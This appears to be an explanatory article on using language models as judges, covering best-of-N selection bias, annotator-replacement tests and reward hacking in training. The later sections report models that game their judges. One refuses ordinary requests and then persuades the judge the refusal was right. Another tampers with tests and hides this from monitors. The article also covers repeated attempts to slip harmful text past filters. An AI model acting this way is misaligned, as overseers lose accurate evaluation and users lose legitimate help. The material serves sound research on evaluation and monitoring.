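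A judge can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

People can also choose which outputs to label. With 1,000 labels, they could check all 590 flags in the example, find the 95 harmful outputs, and use the remaining 410 labels on a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. They would probably find no harmful outputs in that sample, which would put the base rate between about 1.0% and 1.6%. Labelling 1,000 random outputs instead would typically give a wider range, about 0.4% to 1.6%.

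### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether to use a judge in place of a person. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the remaining people. The judge passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people.

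Because the judge is cheaper, Calderon and colleagues let it trail people by up to 20 percentage points when they are experts, 15 when they are trained annotators and 10 when they are crowd workers. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but it may still be worse than a person.

They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed, though one of the nine required four labelled examples in the prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where the experts agreed only 66% of the time. When experts disagree that much, it is hard to show that anyone matches the group better than anyone else, so failing on MT-Bench is weak evidence against the judges. Combining several models did no better than adding examples to one model's prompt.

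The original test requires several people to label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing small groups of labels and replacing one human label with the judge's. About 100 items are often enough.

Neither test would be very informative about a rare harm without a special sample. At a base rate of 1%, about one in 100 random outputs is harmful, so even a judge that labeled every output harmless would do well. A judge that passes either test can still report the wrong rate, because a person with 5% error rates would also report 5.9%.

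### Choosing the highest score favours mistakes

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so the winner is overrated on average even if the judge's errors average zero across all the answers.

Suppose the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of one point, the judge's errors have the same spread, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be 1.25 points better than a typical one, and the judge will overrate it by another 1.25 points, so its score will make the gain from selection look twice as large as it is. A perfect judge would pick an answer 1.77 points better than a typical one on average.

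Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If one answer in 1,000 had a feature that made the judge give it a 10 even though it was bad, the average score would change by less than 0.01 points, so someone measuring the model's quality could ignore the error. But such an answer would appear on 1.6% of prompts when a system chooses among 16 answers, and on 63% when it chooses among 1,000. Averaging repeated calls to the judge would not help.

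A user trying to get harmful text past a filter can search in the same way. If a judge misses 5% of harmful outputs and its misses are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict good selection?

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts quite well how good the answers it selects will be. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, then used each of 113 reward models to choose one. The correlation between the reward models' scores and the average quality of their choices was 0.87, so the scores account for about three-quarters of the variance in quality. The correlation was highest for the factuality domain and lower for Focus and Ties.

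The reward models in this experiment ranged from weak to strong, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. The benchmark would probably be less useful for choosing between two of the strongest models.

A judge's correlation with reference scores can overstate how well it selects answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers. But choosing the answer it rated highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing.

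The overall correlation is misleading because some prompts get better answers than others. A judge that scores every answer to an easy prompt high and every answer to a hard prompt low will correlate well with the reference scores, even if it can't rank the answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the two was only 0.27.

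Ties made selection worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it compared answers directly on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The judge could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show. However, Landesberg found that direct comparison didn't always help as much when choosing among four answers.

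These results are compatible with Malik and colleagues' 0.87, because RewardBench 2 tests choices among responses to the same prompt, and selection makes the same kind of choice. An overall correlation can also be raised by scores that reflect which prompts are hard.

### What happens when a model trains on a judge's scores?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring by writing answers that the judge overrates, which is called reward hacking.

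Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a standard version trained directly on preference data. Above a modest level of accuracy, a reward model's benchmark score made little difference to the trained model's results.

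A reward model's compatibility with the training setup mattered more than its score on RewardBench 2. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different base model than the model being trained, or had learned from a different kind of prompt, even if it was among the best on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues reported the best point in each training run, so their figures could leave out some reward hacking that happened later.

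In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as training continues. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then used these smaller judges to train other models and scored the results with GPT-OSS-120B.

The models learned to earn almost the maximum score from whichever judge trained them. With ordinary judges, which gave a score without reasoning first, the scores that GPT-OSS-120B gave the models rose for a while and then fell. Larger ordinary judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B before training was a poor predictor of the outcome, as the table shows (1 is perfect agreement).

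| Judge used in training | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained only on final scores | 0.85 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, also trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.86 | High |

Liu and colleagues found that the best-performing model had learned to deceive judges, which casts doubt on the last judge's apparent success where the others failed. In all of the 100 or so replies they inspected, the model declined an ordinary request, then added text that persuaded the judge that declining was right.

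The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's replies to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the deceptive 8-billion-parameter model above several leading systems of 2025. Rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to warn it about the trick did not fix the problem.

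Reasoning therefore made these judges better at imitating GPT-OSS-120B, including its weaknesses. A developer who checked the trained model only with another judge would have concluded that training had gone very well.

### Judges that watch for reward hacking

A developer can also use a judge to detect reward hacking during training and penalise it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B. In the main experiment, the model had to solve programming problems but could also earn full marks by tampering with the tests. Most training runs still ended in reward hacking when an ordinary judge monitored them.

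The model learned to make its cheating look legitimate to the judge, Qwen3 235B, whose accuracy fell by 43% in three runs. The accuracy of three other judges on the same outputs fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. Adding those judges to a panel later would have left much of the problem in place.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose verdicts were correct except for random errors on 10% or 30% of outputs. These monitors matched or beat real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Random errors have no pattern, so the model can't learn to cause them.

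A monitor that is right 90% of the time can be enough to make honesty the better choice under these rewards. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points but loses 3 whenever the monitor catches it, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points if the program runs and another 3 if it is correct, which happens about 35% of the time. False alarms take away 0.3 on average, leaving 1.25. If the model finds a way of writing that a real monitor catches only half the time, cheating averages 2.0 points and becomes the better choice.

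By the same calculation, a monitor with random errors must be right more than about 83% of the time to remove the incentive to cheat. Random errors weaken the penalty for cheating and apply it to some honest work, but training can't make them more frequent.

### Which errors can averaging remove, and which can training exploit?

| Type of error | Can averaging remove it? | Can training exploit it? |
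|---|---|---|
| Random variation between calls | Yes, with repeated calls | No, though it slows learning |
| The same harshness or leniency towards every answer | Not with repeated calls, but human labels can correct it | No, if training compares answers to the same prompt |
| One judge's preference for a feature such as length | Not with repeated calls, but a panel can reduce it | Yes |
| A weakness that many judges share | No | Yes, and other judges may not notice |

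Training already averages out much of a judge's random variation, because the model learns from thousands of scores. Calling the judge repeatedly can make each score more accurate, but it also makes the judge's consistent errors easier for the model to learn. With a panel, the model gains less from exploiting one judge's weakness, but the models in both experiments found tricks that worked on several judges. This might be expected, since even unanimous panels can be wrong.

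In Wong and colleagues' tests, four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it. After training, Qwen3-4B solved 19.4% of the programming problems honestly with GLM 5.1 as the judge, and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Reasoning made Qwen3 235B harder to fool but GLM 5.1 easier to fool.

Using easier training problems also reduced reward hacking. Without any monitor, every run on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones, where honest attempts succeeded more often. In a separate test with medical questions, Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with a stronger judge and a lower threshold for penalties. The model then agreed with patients' wrong guesses only as often as it did when training did not reward such agreement. These results all come from one small model, and a larger one might find subtler tricks.

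Because training changes the outputs, error rates measured beforehand may no longer apply. Suppose a judge's miss rate rises from 5% to 50% during training, while its false alarm rate stays at 5%. If 10% of the trained model's outputs are harmful, the judge will flag 9.5% of them as harmful, and the correction formula with the old error rates will give 5%, half the true rate. To get the right answer, the developer needs people to label a new sample of the trained model's outputs.
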